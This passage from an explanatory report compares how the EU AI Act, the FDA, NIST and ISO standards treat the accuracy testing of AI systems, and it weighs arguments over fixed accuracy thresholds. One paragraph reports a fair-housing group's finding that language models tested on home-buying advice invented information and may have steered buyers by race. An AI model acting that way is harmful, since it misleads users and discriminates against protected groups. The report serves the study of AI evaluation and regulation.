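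Most of these duties were set to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. One reason was a delay in the European standards meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into specific tests.

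The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these *harmonised standards*. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted a faster procedure, aiming to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. Existing international standards don't fully match the Act. A study cited by Rao and colleagues found that "AI system" has a different meaning in the ISO standards it examined than in the Act.

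### Medical devices that change after approval

American companies need the FDA's authorisation before they can sell most AI systems that count as medical devices. If they later make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, they normally need to apply again. This worked for scanners that stayed the same for years, but a company that wants to retrain its model every few months would have to keep applying.

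Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company wants to retrain its system for reading chest scans on images from a new type of scanner. In its plan, it could commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 90% of tumours in a test set that wasn't used in training. If the retrained system meets that threshold, the company can release it without another application.

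In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers to explain how they established the reference for their tests, how uncertain it is, and, if clinicians' judgement was the reference, how much the clinicians disagreed. It also asks developers to report results with confidence intervals, and separately for relevant groups of patients.

The FDA has been less specific about how devices should perform once in use. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual fall in accuracy. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment, without creating new duties, on how to detect such changes, which metrics and data to use, and what should trigger a response.

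### The requirements compared

| Question | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | ISO/IEC 4213 and 25059 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reference? | The tester | The organisation using the standard | The provider | The developer, but the FDA reviews the choice |
| Must the reference's error be reported? | No duty | No duty | No, but test data must be as free of errors as possible | Draft guidance asks for its uncertainty |
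| Is calibration required? | No | No | No explicit duty, only accuracy | No general rule |
| Are results needed by group? | No duty | No duty | Yes, in the technical documentation | Draft guidance asks for them |
| What happens after a change? | No duty | No duty | New assessment if the change is substantial and wasn't planned in advance | New application if the change is significant and not in an authorised plan |

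The row on calibration leaves a large gap. In the 1,000-answer example, the provider could declare an accuracy of 68% without mentioning that answers given with 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time. Users who rely on confidence to decide which answers to check need to know about this overconfidence at least as much as they need the overall accuracy.

In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations raise a separate objection to NIST's draft. When AI is used in areas such as housing and lending, they want NIST to recommend monitoring after deployment and separate results for groups protected by civil-rights law. When the Alliance tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses by race, its staff found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated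 scoring had missed. The organisations also warn that monitoring can break down if it relies on a judge model that a company later withdraws.

### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Supporters of numerical minimums want rules that regulators can enforce and that help buyers compare products. Suppose a provider correctly declares that its CV-screening tool is 82% accurate. An authority that considers this too low has to argue that 82% isn't "appropriate" for hiring, and experts may disagree. If the law required 85% on a specified test, the authority could check compliance by running the test.

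The Princeton University researchers point to aviation, where aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. They suggest that similar thresholds could help people decide whether to deploy an AI system. But they note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone, so a single threshold for each system wouldn't be enough.

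Critics doubt that any single number could suit many uses. In a draft on its measurement research, NIST rejects the idea of one meaningful metric for all of AI. Even within one use, a simple threshold can pick the wrong system. In the wristband example, a rule requiring 95% accuracy would pass the program that always answers "normal" and fail the model that scored 94%.

Thresholds also encourage gaming. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less informative once people are under pressure to hit it. A system below the threshold can also pass without cheating. If the minimum is 90%, a system that is really 89% accurate has nearly a 40% chance of passing a 200-case test by luck, and about a 90% chance of passing at least once if the company may try five times with fresh cases. Requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 90% would cut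 this system's chance to about one in fifty per attempt, because it would need at least 187 correct answers. But many systems that really are above 90% would then fail too, unless the test were larger.

A third objection is that thresholds go out of date. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that AI standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A required score of 50% on SWE-Bench Pro would have gone from impossible to easy in eight months, and most legislatures take longer than that to pass a law.

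The risks that developers will game a test and that it will become outdated are stronger arguments against fixing the questions than against fixing a minimum score. A regulator could keep the minimum score and regularly replace the questions, without showing them to developers in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data, beginning with models that handle both images and text. The objection that uses differ is harder to answer, and it supports setting a separate minimum score for each use.

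In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, after a trial that compared its results with readings of more detailed images by specialists at an independent centre. Targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity were set before the main trial, and the system reached 87% and 91%. However, the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could have been below the target.

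The AI Act requires providers to set thresholds in advance but lets them choose what those thresholds are. An authority can hold a provider to its own threshold, which is easier than arguing about what counts as "appropriate" accuracy. But a provider that expects trouble has a reason to choose a low threshold, and until the harmonised standards are in place, the authority has little to compare it with.
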